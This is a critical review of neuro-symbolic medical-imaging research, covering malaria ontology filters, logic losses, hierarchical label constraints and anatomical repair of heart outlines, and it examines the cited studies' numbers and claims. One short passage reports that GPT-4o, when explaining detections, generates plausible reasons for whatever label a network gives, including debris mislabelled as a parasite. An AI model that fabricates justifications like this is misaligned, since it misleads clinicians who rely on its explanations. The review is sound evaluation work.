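Jillahi and colleagues give that exclusion as their example, calling a ring-stage P. vivax biologically implausible, but it is an ordinary finding. The ring is the parasite's first stage in the red blood cell, and P. vivax must pass through it to reach the later stages. *Malaria*, a laboratory reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has seven photographs of P. vivax rings. Another CDC photograph, from 1973, shows a young P. vivax parasite "in its characteristic ring shape". Rings are also one of the four classes of infected cell in the Broad Institute's public dataset, *P. vivax (malaria) infected human blood smears*.

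The CDC lists ring, trophozoite, schizont and gametocyte among the stages found in blood for all four species, so all 16 combinations of species and stage are possible. An accurate ontology would never reject a label for pairing one species with one stage. Yet the filter removed 5.7% of the machine-made labels, which the team attributes to conflicts between stage and species. Some of the rejected regions may have been labelled with two species or two stages at once, which would be a real contradiction. Otherwise, the filter rejected combinations that do occur.

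The paper does not list its axioms, so it is unclear whether the filter excluded P. vivax rings. Its description of the images omits rings from the stages, but its description of the network includes them. If the filter did exclude P. vivax rings, it would have deleted every correct label of one but kept those that the first network mislabeled as P. falciparum, because P. falciparum rings are allowed. The second network would then have learned from the mistakes without seeing the correct labels. If a laboratory mistakes a patient's P. vivax infection for P. falciparum, the patient might not receive primaquine and could relapse.

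An axiom that treats rare combinations as impossible would also be dangerous. According to the CDC, P. falciparum schizonts rarely appear in circulating blood except in severe cases, so a rule against them would remove examples from the sickest patients. Jillahi and colleagues' ontology seems to avoid this error, because they give a P. falciparum schizont as an example of a label that passes.

Pellet cannot detect that an axiom is medically wrong, a problem that affects medical ontologies in general. When a label and an axiom conflict, the program always discards the label.

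Even with correct axioms, the filter would miss many mistakes. The CDC warns that microscopists sometimes cannot tell P. vivax from P. ovale, and the filter would accept a label that confuses them because both species are possible at every stage. The malaria system's network provides only the species and the stage, so a stricter filter would need other evidence, such as the size of the red blood cell. P. vivax trophozoites enlarge the cell to 1.5 to 2 times its normal size, while P. malariae leaves it normal or slightly shrunken. A program that measured the cell could therefore reject the label "P. malariae" for a trophozoite in a cell twice the normal size.

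### Where the images came from

Jillahi and colleagues say they took their 6,000 images from the Malaria Parasite Image Database (MP-IDB), and that it contains 27,558 images. Loddo, Di Ruberto and colleagues, who created the database, report in *MP-IDB* (2019) that it contains 229 images with 840 parasites.

The figure of 27,558 matches a different collection, from the US National Library of Medicine, in which each image shows a single cell and half of the cells are infected. Rajaraman, Antani and colleagues used these images in *Pre-trained convolutional neural networks as feature extractors toward improved malaria parasite detection* (2018) and report that the infected patients all had P. falciparum. *A Semantic Ontology-Driven Explainable Classifier for Identifying Plasmodium Species and Stages* (Jillahi, Ayem and Samuel, 2024), an earlier paper also led by Jillahi, gives the same figure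 for a set of infected and uninfected cells. The later paper may mix up the two collections.

Neither collection could easily supply the study's images, so the problem is more than a citation error. The team describes a balanced set covering four species and three stages: trophozoite, schizont and gametocyte. Equal shares would mean about 500 images for each combination of species and stage. The National Library of Medicine's single-cell collection has only one species. MP-IDB has all four, but only one P. vivax schizont and one P. ovale schizont. The whole database has fewer images than the 500 that the pathologists labelled.

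Cutting large images into tiles, or adding rotated copies, produces more images but no new parasites. The same parasite can then appear in both the training and the test set, so a network can score well by recognising it. Loddo, Fadda and Di Ruberto (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Convolutional Networks for Malaria Diagnosis*, prevented this by dividing MP-IDB into training and test images before making extra copies. Jillahi and colleagues rotated and zoomed images but do not report whether they divided the set first.

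### Can 5.7% of the labels explain 12 points of Dice?

The main experiment compared three networks with the same design and training settings but different labels:

| Measure | Expert labels | Filtered machine labels | Unfiltered machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Pixels labelled correctly | 92.7% | 90.5% | 82.1% |
| Predictions that agree with the ontology | 94.2% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
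| Trust, out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Jillahi and colleagues conclude that the ontology made machine labels nearly as useful as expert ones. The difference between the expert and filtered versions was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but this does not show that the two are equivalent.

The gain from 0.71 to 0.83 is surprisingly large for a filter that removed so few labels. If every removed label were completely wrong and the unfiltered network repeated such errors at the same rate on the test images, each affected parasite would score 0 instead of at most 1. Even under these generous assumptions, the errors would lower the average Dice score by only about 0.06, half of the observed difference. The filter also deletes wrong labels without supplying the right ones.

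Experiments with deliberately damaged labels had mixed results. In *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019), random errors in the outlines of brain tumours lowered the Dice score only from 0.872 to 0.868, while consistently enlarging and shrinking the outlines lowered it to 0.853 and 0.836 respectively. *Robustness study of noisy annotation in deep learning based medical image segmentation* (2020) found a larger drop, from 0.92 to 0.82, as the number of noisy training cases rose, but it tested noise in up to 100% of the cases. Wrong species labels may do more harm than inaccurate outlines, so these results do not rule out a 12-point effect from removing 5.7% of the labels, but they make it unlikely that the removal was the only cause.

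The ontology scores support the same conclusion. About 5.7% of the unfiltered labels broke the rules, but 21.6% of the predictions from the network trained on them did. A network that imitates its training labels would normally break the rules about as often as the labels do. Either the two percentages measure different things, or the networks differed in some way besides the filter.

One possible cause is the test set. Jillahi and colleagues set aside 10% of the images for testing, which would be 600, but they describe expert outlines for only 500. Some test images may therefore have had machine-made labels. If the team tested each network against labels from its own method, the filter would have removed awkward cases from one network's test set as well as its training set. It is also unclear whether the "expert" network learned from 500 images or 6,000.

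A better ablation would train one more network after deleting 5.7% of the labels at random, and another after deleting the 5.7% in which SegNet was least confident. If the axioms add anything, the ontology filter should beat both on the same expert-labelled test images. The pathologists could also inspect a sample of the rejected labels to see how many were wrong, which would test the axioms directly and take far less time than outlining new images.

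### Scoring a system with its own rules

Jillahi and colleagues calculated "semantic grounding accuracy", the third row of the table, with the same ontology they used for filtering, so it isn't separate evidence for the filter. The rise from 78.4% to 92.6% shows only that the labels became more consistent with the ontology. Labelling every parasite a P. falciparum gametocyte would be 100% consistent with it.

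A false axiom would make the measure misleading as well as uninformative. If the ontology excluded P. vivax rings, a network would lose points for recognising them but not for missing them. The network trained on expert labels broke the rules in 5.8% of its predictions, and nobody can tell how many of these were the network's errors without a check from outside the ontology. One such check is PCR, a laboratory method that identifies the species from its DNA. CDC recommends such molecular tests when the species is uncertain from the parasite's appearance.

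One of the scores for SGMCE, Issah and colleagues' system, has a similar problem. A network finds parasites in blood smears, and the language model GPT-4o explains each finding. GPT-4o's instructions include a knowledge base that describes how each species looks, compiled from World Health Organization teaching material. The score measures the share of a species' listed features that appear in the explanation. The average was 0.91, but this mostly shows that GPT-4o repeated its instructions.

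### Explanations that recite a definition

Jillahi and colleagues' system also explains its labels. When the network labels a region as a P. falciparum schizont, Pellet looks up that class in the ontology and adds an "expected feature", Maurer's clefts, which are coarse dots in the infected red blood cell. The team acknowledges that the network has not detected any clefts and notes that standard images often lack the resolution to show them.

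The explanation therefore depends only on the label. Every region labelled as a P. falciparum schizont gets the same text, so the text cannot help a doctor tell whether the label is right. It accurately describes what the ontology contains but does not explain why the network assigned the label.

The expected feature could still prompt a doctor to look for it. But the CDC lists Maurer's clefts as rare in schizonts and visible only with certain staining, so a doctor who does not find them learns little about whether the label is right. For a gametocyte, the expected feature is a nucleus, which does not distinguish a gametocyte from other stages.

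The 2024 system reported features as observed instead of expected. In one example, it reported both Maurer's clefts and Schüffner's dots and classified both as signs of P. falciparum. CDC associates the clefts with P. falciparum but the dots with P. vivax and P. ovale. Both could appear in one smear if the patient had two infections, but a useful filter would at least have flagged the combination for a human to check.

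Three parasitologists rated the explanations in the 2026 study without being told which method had produced them. They gave the filtered version 4.4 out of 5 for trust, against 3.6 for the unfiltered one, and commented that the ontology's statements added transparency. Since those statements are definitions, the ratings mainly measure plausibility. The study did not test whether the parasitologists relied on the system less when it was wrong. Larger studies of melanoma diagnosis have examined this through doctors' decisions. The paper also uses Fleiss' kappa to measure interpretability, reporting 0.77 for the filtered version and 0.61 for the unfiltered one. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, so it would also be high if they agreed on which explanations were bad.

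Other systems take the features from the image. In *MorphXAI* (2026), clinicians labelled the visible features of three parasite species, and the network learned to output these features along with each detection. SGMCE doesn't need these labels because a program measures 14 properties of each parasite, such as its roundness and the number of dots of chromatin (the parasite's genetic material). The program then checks GPT-4o's statements against these measurements.

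On average, 97% of the statements that SGMCE could check for each parasite agreed with the measurements. This is partly because GPT-4o receives the measurements in its instructions, but the check still found errors. GPT-4o described the outlines of ten P. vivax parasites as irregular, and none of these descriptions matched the measurements. Irregular, spreading forms are typical of growing P. vivax parasites, so GPT-4o was probably describing the species instead of the parasite in the image.

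Issah and colleagues check whether a statement fits the image, but not whether the feature it describes influenced the network that chose the species. They warn that if this network confidently labels debris as a parasite, GPT-4o will generate reasons to support the label.

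## Brain, liver and spine images: medical rules written into training

In the malaria system, Pellet either accepts or rejects a label, but training requires a number that falls gradually as the network comes closer to obeying a rule. Researchers who write medical rules into the training loss therefore have to translate each rule from logic into arithmetic, and how they translate it affects what the network learns.

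### From a rule to a penalty

A limit on a single quantity is the easiest rule to translate. Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah (2024), in *Symbolic-AI-Fusion Deep Learning (SAIF-DL)*, give the example that a battery's charging voltage V must not exceed 4.2 volts. The penalty is the excess:

penalty = max(0, V − 4.2)

A prediction of 4.5 V adds 0.3 to the loss, one of 4.3 V adds 0.1, and anything up to 4.2 V adds nothing. Each small step towards the limit lowers the loss, so the network can learn from the rule before its predictions fully satisfy it.

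The team tested such penalties on 1,000 artificial points, each with two coordinates between 0 and 1. The correct label was 1 if the coordinates added up to more than 1. The rule required the label 1 whenever the first coordinate exceeded 0.8. With the penalty, the share of predictions that satisfied the rule rose from 78% to 95%, and accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.7%. But the rule is wrong for about a tenth of the points it covers, such as (0.85, 0.05). A perfect classifier would therefore satisfy it only about 90% of the time, so a network that satisfies it 95% of the time must be mislabelling roughly half of the exceptions. Accuracy probably rose anyway because the network had not finished learning a simple boundary, so even a slightly wrong rule helped.

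Rules that contain "and", "not" or "all" need extra mathematical definitions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that Logic Tensor Networks, a widely used framework, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the default version, "not A" becomes 1 − A, and "A and B" becomes A × B. The simple rule loss for a film labelled both "normal" and "effusion" is an example of this "and", because it multiplied the two scores.

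A rule about all patients or all images combines many degrees of truth, u₁ to uₙ, into one:

for all = 1 − ( (1/n) × Σ (1 − uᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

Suppose three images satisfy a rule to the degrees 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and p is 2. They fall short of full truth by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The squares of these shortfalls are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.64, and their average is 0.22. The square root of 0.22 is about 0.47. Subtracting this from 1 gives the degree to which "all three images obey the rule" is true, about 0.53.

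The number p sets how strict the formula is (*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, 2026). With p = 1, the formula is a plain average and gives 0.67. With p = 10, it gives 0.28, close to the worst image's 0.2. A higher p also concentrates training on the worst violations. At p = 2, the image at 0.2 affects the weights eight times as strongly as either of the others because its shortfall is eight times as large. A similar formula for "at least one" averages the degrees of truth instead of the shortfalls and gives 0.74 for the same three images.

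DL2, another logic loss, measures how far a prediction is from satisfying a rule. The condition "a is at most b" has a loss of max(0, a − b), as in the battery example. DL2 adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies the losses of those joined by "or", so an "or" rule has zero loss if any of its conditions is satisfied.

### Four rules about the hippocampus

The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain that is important for memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors can measure the shrinkage once somebody has outlined it. Bergamin, Dimitri and Aiolli (2025), in *Integrating Background Knowledge in Medical Semantic Segmentation with Logic Tensor Networks*, trained a standard segmentation network, SwinUNETR, to outline its front and rear parts on MRI scans. They wrote four rules, partly from general medical knowledge and partly after looking at the network's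 mistakes, such as a thin rim of "rear" drawn around the front part:

- The front part is connected to the rear part.
- The front part does not contain the rear part.
- The rear part does not contain the front part.
- The two parts have similar volumes.

The system also treats agreement with the expert's outline, measured by an approximate Dice score, as a rule. The loss is 1 minus the combined truth of all the rules, so it has no separate λ. Instead, the connection and volume rules each have a setting for how quickly their truth falls when an outline breaks them.

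The team had 394 scans and repeated the experiment five times, each time training on a different 80% and testing on the rest. To simulate a shortage of data, they also trained on a quarter and on a twentieth of the training scans. The table gives the average Dice score and its standard deviation over the five repetitions:

| Training data | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 315 scans) | 0.855 ± 0.013 | 0.863 ± 0.016 |
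| 25% (about 79 scans) | 0.833 ± 0.040 | 0.839 ± 0.018 |
| 5% (about 16 scans) | 0.743 ± 0.112 | 0.772 ± 0.032 |

Bergamin and colleagues conclude that the rules help most when data are scarce. The average rose most with 16 scans, by 0.029, but every gain in the table is smaller than the variation between repetitions. A small gain could still be real if it appeared in all five repetitions, but the team reports neither the result of each repetition nor a significance test.

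The standard deviation fell from 0.112 to 0.032, which is more striking than the rise in the average. This fall could be due to just one of the networks without rules doing badly. If four of them had scored 0.79 and the fifth 0.54, their average and standard deviation would be about the same as the reported values. The rules would then have prevented one bad result while slightly lowering the other four scores. That would still be useful to a hospital with only 16 labelled scans, but it is not the same benefit as producing better outlines in general.

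For the networks trained on all the data, the team also measured how well the outlines obeyed the rules:

| Measure | Expert outlines | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness (higher is better) | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Nesting violations (lower is better) | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.34 ± 0.16 |
| Volume similarity (higher is better) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The connectedness rule had no room to improve the results, because the network without rules already matched the experts. Volume similarity was perfect everywhere. The team takes this as a sign that the network learns the rule easily from data, but the rule's tolerance is a simpler explanation. The rule penalises a difference in volume only above 5,000 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels). Each voxel is a 1 mm cube, so the tolerance is 5 cm³, while a whole human hippocampus usually measures about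 3 to 4 cm³. A network could label the whole hippocampus "front" and still get a perfect score on this rule. Only an outline far larger than the hippocampus could break it, which might happen early in training but is unlikely in a finished network.

Nesting violations fell from 0.43 to 0.34 but remained far above the experts' 0.07. The nesting test draws straight lines between random points in one part and checks whether any line passes through the other part. Even a correct outline can fail, because a line between two points in a curved region may cross the neighbouring part. More importantly, the published algorithm returns only "true" or "false", which, like Pellet's verdict, has no slope for training to follow. Unless the team's code uses a smoother version, the nesting rule could measure violations but not train the network to avoid them.

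Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the "for all" formula rather than the anatomical rules. The formula also covers the Dice scores, so training concentrates on the scans with the worst outlines, which could by itself prevent occasional failures. An ablation could test this by keeping the formula and removing the four anatomical rules. With only 16 training scans, a network may also make cruder mistakes that the connection rule can correct, but the team did not report rule violations for those networks.

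### Rules in place of missing scans

Rules could plausibly help when a dataset is small, because each labelled scan shows a network one example of correct anatomy, while a rule applies to every patient. A network trained on thousands of scans will probably have learned the rule already, but one trained on 16 may not have.

Hudler, Thaler and Urschler (2026), in *Evaluation of Anatomical Shape Priors in Deep Learning-Based Cardiac Multi-Compartment Segmentation*, tested this kind of knowledge with only 20 labelled CT scans of the heart. They trained a 3D U-Net, a common segmentation network, to outline seven structures, and then added one of three penalties based on the training scans:

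| Penalty | Dice score on 40 test scans |
|---|---|
| None | 90.85% |
| Unusual volume of a structure | 90.85% |
| Unusual position or overall shape | 90.84% |
| Unusual distances and angles between structures | 88.98% |

On a further 20 scans, the first two penalties raised the score by about 0.2 points and the third lowered it by 0.3. Hudler and colleagues suggest that the plain network had already learned where the parts of the heart belong. Its remaining errors were mostly at the boundaries, and a rule about total volume or the angle between two chambers does little to correct those. Doubling the resolution of the images raised the plain network's score to 92.05%, a larger gain than any penalty produced.

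Data augmentation may partly explain why the hippocampus network seemed to gain from rules when the heart network did not. This standard practice means training on rotated, stretched or otherwise altered copies of each scan. Bergamin and colleagues used none for the hippocampus, while Hudler and colleagues used it extensively for the heart. Augmentation is an easy way to get more from a small dataset, so an experiment without it probably overstates how much a hospital would gain from rules.

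Penalties for unusual anatomy can also hide signs of disease. Doctors often look for an enlarged heart chamber, and a penalty that pulls the chamber's outline towards the average would hide part of the enlargement. The rule that the hippocampus has two connected parts avoids this problem because it holds for both sick and healthy patients.

An even smaller study concerns cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026), in *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, a paper for a workshop at the MICCAI medical imaging conference, had MRI data from 19 patients. They trained a small network to recognise cirrhosis and tried three ways of adding clinical knowledge:

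- They used it to choose which measurements the network received.
- They wrote clinical rules as a DL2 loss.
- They used the rules in adversarial training, which exposes the network to deliberately altered inputs, in this case altered with the help of the rules.

For example, a rule might require a cirrhosis score of at least 0.5 for any patient with a clearly enlarged spleen. A score of 0.3 would add 0.2 to the loss. Adversarial training could look for small changes to that patient's measurements that push the score below 0.5, and train the network on the altered case.

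Choosing the measurements by clinical knowledge gave consistently better results than an approach based on radiomics, which automatically calculates many numerical features from an image. The logic loss and the adversarial training brought only small gains, which varied considerably between repetitions. Such variation is hard to avoid with 19 patients. Splitting them into five test groups would leave three or four patients in each, so one changed diagnosis would move a group's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. The study supports using medical knowledge when data are scarce, but the clearest benefit came from choosing the measurements before training, which required no logic loss.

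### Spine X-rays: risk that rises with deformity

In spondylolisthesis, a vertebra slips out of line with its neighbour. Doctors grade the slip by its size, so a larger slip should not lower a system's estimate of the risk. Kaveevorayan, Pitakaso and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Geometric Graph Transformers with Differentiable Radiographic Geometry for Spinal X-Ray Image Analysis*, built this expectation into SpineNeuroSym, a system that sorts spine X-rays into three diseases and three kinds of normal image. The system locates the vertebrae and calculates a slip ratio, the horizontal offset between two neighbours divided by the width of a vertebra. It then applies a monotonic constraint:

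change in predicted risk / change in slip ratio ≥ 0

This rule only sets the direction in which the risk may move. Unlike the rule for an enlarged heart, it has no threshold at which a small measurement error reverses the conclusion.

The team enforces the constraint through a "log barrier", which adds −μ × log(slope) to the loss, where slope is the quantity in the formula above and μ is a weight. If μ is 1, a slope of 1 adds nothing to the loss, a slope of 0.1 adds 2.3 and a slope of 0.01 adds 4.6. This penalty grows without limit as the slope approaches zero, which discourages the network from breaking the rule. But negative numbers have no logarithm, so the formula as printed cannot correct a network that already breaks the rule. The penalty also keeps falling as the slope rises above 1, which rewards the network for reacting more strongly to the slip ratio than the rule requires.

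Kaveevorayan and colleagues write that the penalty guarantees predictions in the right direction. Their own measurements show a high rate of compliance, but not a guarantee:

| Expected relationship | ViT | GAT-Mamba | SpineNeuroSym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger slip, higher risk of spondylolisthesis | 72% | 81% | 97% |
| More uneven sacroiliac joints, higher risk of spondyloarthropathy | 69% | 78% | 95% |
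| Larger curvature angle, higher risk of abnormal curvature | 71% | 79% | 94% |

The sacroiliac joints connect the spine to the pelvis, and spondyloarthropathy is a group of inflammatory diseases that often affects them. ViT and GAT-Mamba are other networks that the team trained on the same images. Besides lacking the rules, they are not designed to calculate slip ratios or joint spacing as SpineNeuroSym does, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of the measurements. In the last row, "abnormal curvature" is not one of SpineNeuroSym's six categories, and the paper does not explain which score the team used for it.

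The team's ablation measured only diagnostic performance. Without the rules, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.7% and AUROC from 0.941 to 0.912. Without the module that calculates the slip ratio and the other measurements, accuracy was 86.1%. This is odd because the rules depend on those measurements, so removing the module should disable the rules too and lower accuracy at least as much as removing the rules alone. The 0.4-point difference may be chance, since accuracy varied by about 2 points between repetitions, but then the ablation is too imprecise to show what each part contributes. Repeating the directional test on the version without rules would have been more informative.

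A network can also satisfy a monotonic rule while overestimating every patient's risk or measuring the slip ratio wrongly. Medical relationships are not always monotonic, as the team acknowledges. Ankylosing spondylitis, one of the diseases in the spondyloarthropathy category, typically affects both sacroiliac joints equally. A patient with advanced disease may therefore have symmetrical joints, which the second rule associates with the lowest risk.

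### Scores that cannot contradict a hierarchy

All the rules so far are soft constraints. For medical rules that are true by definition, a developer may prefer a hard constraint.

Suppose a label hierarchy for chest X-rays lists pneumonia as a kind of lung opacity, a cloudy area on the film. A network scores one film 0.4 for "lung opacity" and 0.7 for "pneumonia". With a threshold of 0.5, it reports pneumonia but no opacity, which contradicts the hierarchy. A Logic Tensor Network would calculate the violation of the rule "pneumonia implies lung opacity" as 0.7 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.42. During training, the network could reduce this penalty by raising the opacity score or lowering the pneumonia score, depending partly on the labelled examples. The trained network could still produce the same contradiction on a new film.

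Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, make the contradiction impossible. Their method, C-HMCNN, adds a final layer to the network that calculates every score as a maximum:

final score of a label = highest raw score among the label and all its descendants

The final score for "lung opacity" is therefore 0.7. A parent's maximum includes every score in its child's maximum, so a child can never score higher than its parent. This holds for any image and any threshold, however well the network was trained.

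The maximum can spread an error upward, however. Suppose the hierarchy also has a more general label, "abnormal film", and that the film is in fact normal:

| Label | Raw score | Final score | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal film | 0.3 | 0.7 | No |
| Lung opacity | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |
| Pneumonia | 0.7 | 0.7 | No |

Raising the two upper scores removes the contradiction but turns two correct answers into false positives, for a total of three. A doctor might find the result more convincing because the three labels agree, although the two upper scores are copied from the lowest label. If the patient does have pneumonia, the same calculation corrects two missed findings. A developer could instead lower the child's score to match its parent's, which would remove the false positive here but miss a real pneumonia. Both repairs satisfy the hierarchy, which contains no information about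 which score is wrong.

The maximum also causes a problem in training. Suppose a patient has a lung opacity but not pneumonia, and the raw scores are 0.1 for opacity and 0.3 for pneumonia. The final opacity score is then 0.3, taken from pneumonia. Training with an ordinary loss would raise that score by raising the pneumonia score, even though the patient does not have pneumonia. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz therefore changed the loss so that when a parent label is present, its score can come only from itself or from children that are also present. Training then raises the opacity score and lowers the pneumonia score. The correction matters more in deep hierarchies. With an ordinary loss, training would lower the score of a wrong label with ten correct ancestors only if that score exceeded 0.91.

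C-HMCNN had the best results on 17 of 20 datasets. On the two X-ray datasets, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.956 and 0.927, against 0.950 and 0.920 for the best competitor. The X-ray labels describe features such as the body system shown, not diseases. The ablation covered only eight gene-function datasets, where the special loss added between 0.001 and 0.014 to the same measure, so the hierarchy's contribution on medical images remains unmeasured.

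Later work has largely kept the method. *TLMCM Network for Medical Image Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2023) uses both the maximum and the special loss for medical images, and *GHiML* (2026), which classifies seabed images, still calls C-HMCNN the predominant framework for constrained hierarchical classification. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz themselves extended the method from hierarchies to more general logical rules in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021).

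### Heart outlines with anatomical guarantees

No formula for the shape of a heart is as simple as taking a maximum, which is enough to enforce a hierarchy of labels. Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees*, check each finished outline against a list of impossible shapes and repair any that fail. They use 16 criteria for MRI slices across the heart and 12 for ultrasound. An MRI outline fails if, for example, it has a hole in the heart muscle, two left ventricles (the chamber that pumps blood to the body), or a left ventricle that touches the right one. Because the criteria are not part of the training loss, they can be simple yes-or-no tests.

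The repair relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape into a short list of numbers (32 in this case) and can rebuild the shape from them. It works in four steps:

1. The team trains the autoencoder on outlines drawn by experts.
2. A program generates 4 million new lists of numbers, keeping only those that produce shapes that pass every criterion.
3. When a segmentation fails, the autoencoder compresses it, and the program finds the nearest of the 4 million valid lists.
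4. The program moves the failed shape towards that valid one in a series of tests, looking for the smallest change that passes.

This procedure always tries to replace a faulty outline, whereas the malaria filter discards a faulty label. The team applied it to the output of 11 segmentation methods on 1,076 MRI slices. Before the repair, each method had produced between 55 and 572 impossible outlines, including 139 from a method that already used a soft constraint on shape. After the repair, none remained. On 2,000 ultrasound images, the repair eliminated all impossible outlines for six of seven methods, but two remained for the seventh despite the procedure's "guarantee".

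For most methods, the repair hardly changed accuracy. The best method's Dice score fell from 0.926 to 0.923. The worst method had produced 572 anatomically impossible outlines. Repairing them made them possible but lowered the method's Dice score from 0.800 to 0.752 and raised its average error for the left ventricle's ejection fraction, the share of blood pumped out with each beat, from 6.2 to 9.1 percentage points. Painchaud and colleagues do not use the scan during the repair, so the nearest possible heart may differ from the patient's.

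The criteria can also be wrong for a particular patient. The team set the numerical thresholds so that no clinically relevant outline in the training data, which included diseased hearts, would fail them. But if a patient had a ventricular septal defect, a hole in the wall between the ventricles, and a network correctly outlined the two chambers as touching, the program would treat this as an error and close the hole in the outline.

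A direct successor, Jiang, Le Folgoc and Angelini (2026), in *CNVAE*, gives up the search through millions of shapes. It uses a more detailed relative of the autoencoder that learns to generate an outline directly from the scan. Tests on 50 patients from the same MRI collection, with nine criteria, allow a comparison of several approaches:

| Method | Dice score | Anatomically valid outlines |
|---|---|---|
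| Four standard networks (average) | 90.8% | 73.6% |
| U-Net with a soft penalty on shape | 91.5% | 85.3% |
| CNVAE, from the scan | 90.6% | 99.2% |
| CNVAE, correcting another network's outline | 90.8% | 98.0% |

Expert outlines were valid in 99.7% of cases. The soft penalty left about one outline in seven invalid, while CNVAE's validity rate came close to the experts' with almost the same Dice score. CNVAE still doesn't guarantee a valid outline, because nothing checks or rejects the final result. Another network in the study, HighResNet, had a Dice score of 90.3% although only 27.6% of its outlines were valid. A small hole or stray fragment contains few pixels, so it barely changes the Dice score.

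When CNVAE corrected outlines from HighResNet, which were not in its training data, validity rose to 89.9% but the Dice score fell to 89.0%. The correcting version receives only the outline, not the scan, and Jiang and colleagues show examples where it produced an anatomically possible heart that did not match the patient's.

Other methods enforce or repair more general properties of shape. *Topology-Guaranteed Image Segmentation* (2026) enforces constraints on connectivity, width and the number of holes. *Topology Optimization in Medical Image Segmentation with Fast Euler Characteristic* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the Euler characteristic, which for a flat image is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. The method maps where an outline has the wrong value, and a second network corrects those places. Because a network makes the correction, the result is again likely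 but not certain to be valid.

*Anatomy-Aware 3D Mesh Refinement of Pericardium Segmentations on Computed Tomography* (2026) uses the patient's own anatomy to correct the outline of the pericardium, the thin sac around the heart. A small error in this outline can cut off much of the fat that doctors want to measure while barely changing the Dice score. A separate program, TotalSegmentator, first outlines the surrounding organs and bones, which leave only a narrow space where the sac can be. The method then uses these neighbours to generate forces that push the sac's outline into that space, and balances them against other forces that keep the surface smooth. This fits the correction to the individual patient more closely than a library of typical shapes does, but an error in a neighbouring organ's outline can push the sac's outline into the wrong place.

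## Chest X-rays: an ontology that explains heat maps

The criteria for heart outlines change what a system reports, whereas an ontology applied after the network has finished can explain a diagnosis but not correct it. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026) built such a system for chest X-rays in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*. They used VinBigData, which contains 15,000 films from Vietnam on which radiologists had drawn boxes around abnormalities. For training, the team reduced the boxes to a list of labels for each film, covering 14 kinds of abnormality and "no finding".

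### From a film to a heat map

Each film goes through two networks side by side. ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, responds mainly to local detail. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the film into small squares and compares them, even when they are far apart. Together they produce 1,792 numbers describing the film, 768 of them from the transformer. A final layer converts these into 15 probabilities, one for each label. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because a patient can have several findings.

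For each label it reports, the system then draws a heat map with Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017. The last layers of ConvNeXtV2 produce many coarse grids, called feature maps, and each grid shows where in the film one learned pattern is strong. Grad-CAM calculates how much the label's score would rise if a feature map became slightly stronger, and uses the result as that map's weight, w. The heat at each location is the weighted sum of the feature maps A there, with negative sums set to zero:

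heat = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

Suppose there are two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their strengths are 3 and 1, the heat is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. Where they are 0 and 2, the weighted sum is −0.4, and the heat is set to 0 because the sum is negative.

The feature maps come only from ConvNeXtV2, so the heat map omits whatever the transformer contributed, even if that was the decisive evidence for an effusion. The program also rescales every heat map to run from 0 to 1, which makes faint evidence look as vivid as strong evidence.

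### From a heat map to a sentence

To relate the heat to anatomy, the system uses outlines of the lungs and heart from CheXmask, a public collection of masks drawn by another network. A program divides the lungs into upper and lower zones and treats their outer rim as the area near the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. For each label, it then records seven numbers: the predicted probability and the fractions of heat inside the lungs and heart combined, inside the heart alone, in the upper zone, in the lower zone, near the pleura and near the heart.

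The rules use vaguer statements, such as "the heat is mostly in the lower lungs". Like Logic Tensor Networks, fuzzy logic gives such a statement a degree of truth, which is set by a membership function. Almughamisi and colleagues use straight ramps for these functions. For illustration, a ramp might give 0 for fractions of the heat up to 0.2, rise evenly to 1 at 0.6, and stay there. If half the heat lies in the lower lungs, the statement is true to the degree (0.5 − 0.2)/0.4, or 0.75.

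The rule for pleural effusion requires heat that is low in the chest, near the pleura and inside the lungs, along with a sufficient probability. The system multiplies the degrees to which these four conditions are met, so values of 0.75, 0.9, 0.8 and 1 give a rule strength of 0.54. A label can have several rules, and its "ontology support score" is the highest rule strength among them. A short text then describes where the heat lies and gives the probability and the score.

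The ontology is written in OWL and lists each label with its typical location, such as the pleural space for pleural effusion and the aorta for aortic enlargement. It also defines combinations like an enlarged heart with an effusion. The fuzzy rules are separate from the ontology but use its vocabulary.

### Why the accuracy figures do not measure the ontology

The rules run after the classifier, so deleting the ontology would leave all 15 probabilities unchanged. The team also defined a penalty for strong network activity outside the lungs and heart, which could have added anatomical knowledge during training, but they set its weight, λ, to zero because some films had no masks. The AUROCs of 0.9525 on VinBigData and 0.849 on Stanford's CheXpert dataset therefore come from networks that learned from labels alone.

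Some of these figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The CheXpert average includes edema and pneumonia, which are not among VinBigData's 15 labels, so a network trained on VinBigData could not have produced it. The team presents an AUROC of 0.9106 on NIH ChestX-ray14, a large US collection, as external evaluation, but trained that version of the network on NIH X-rays.

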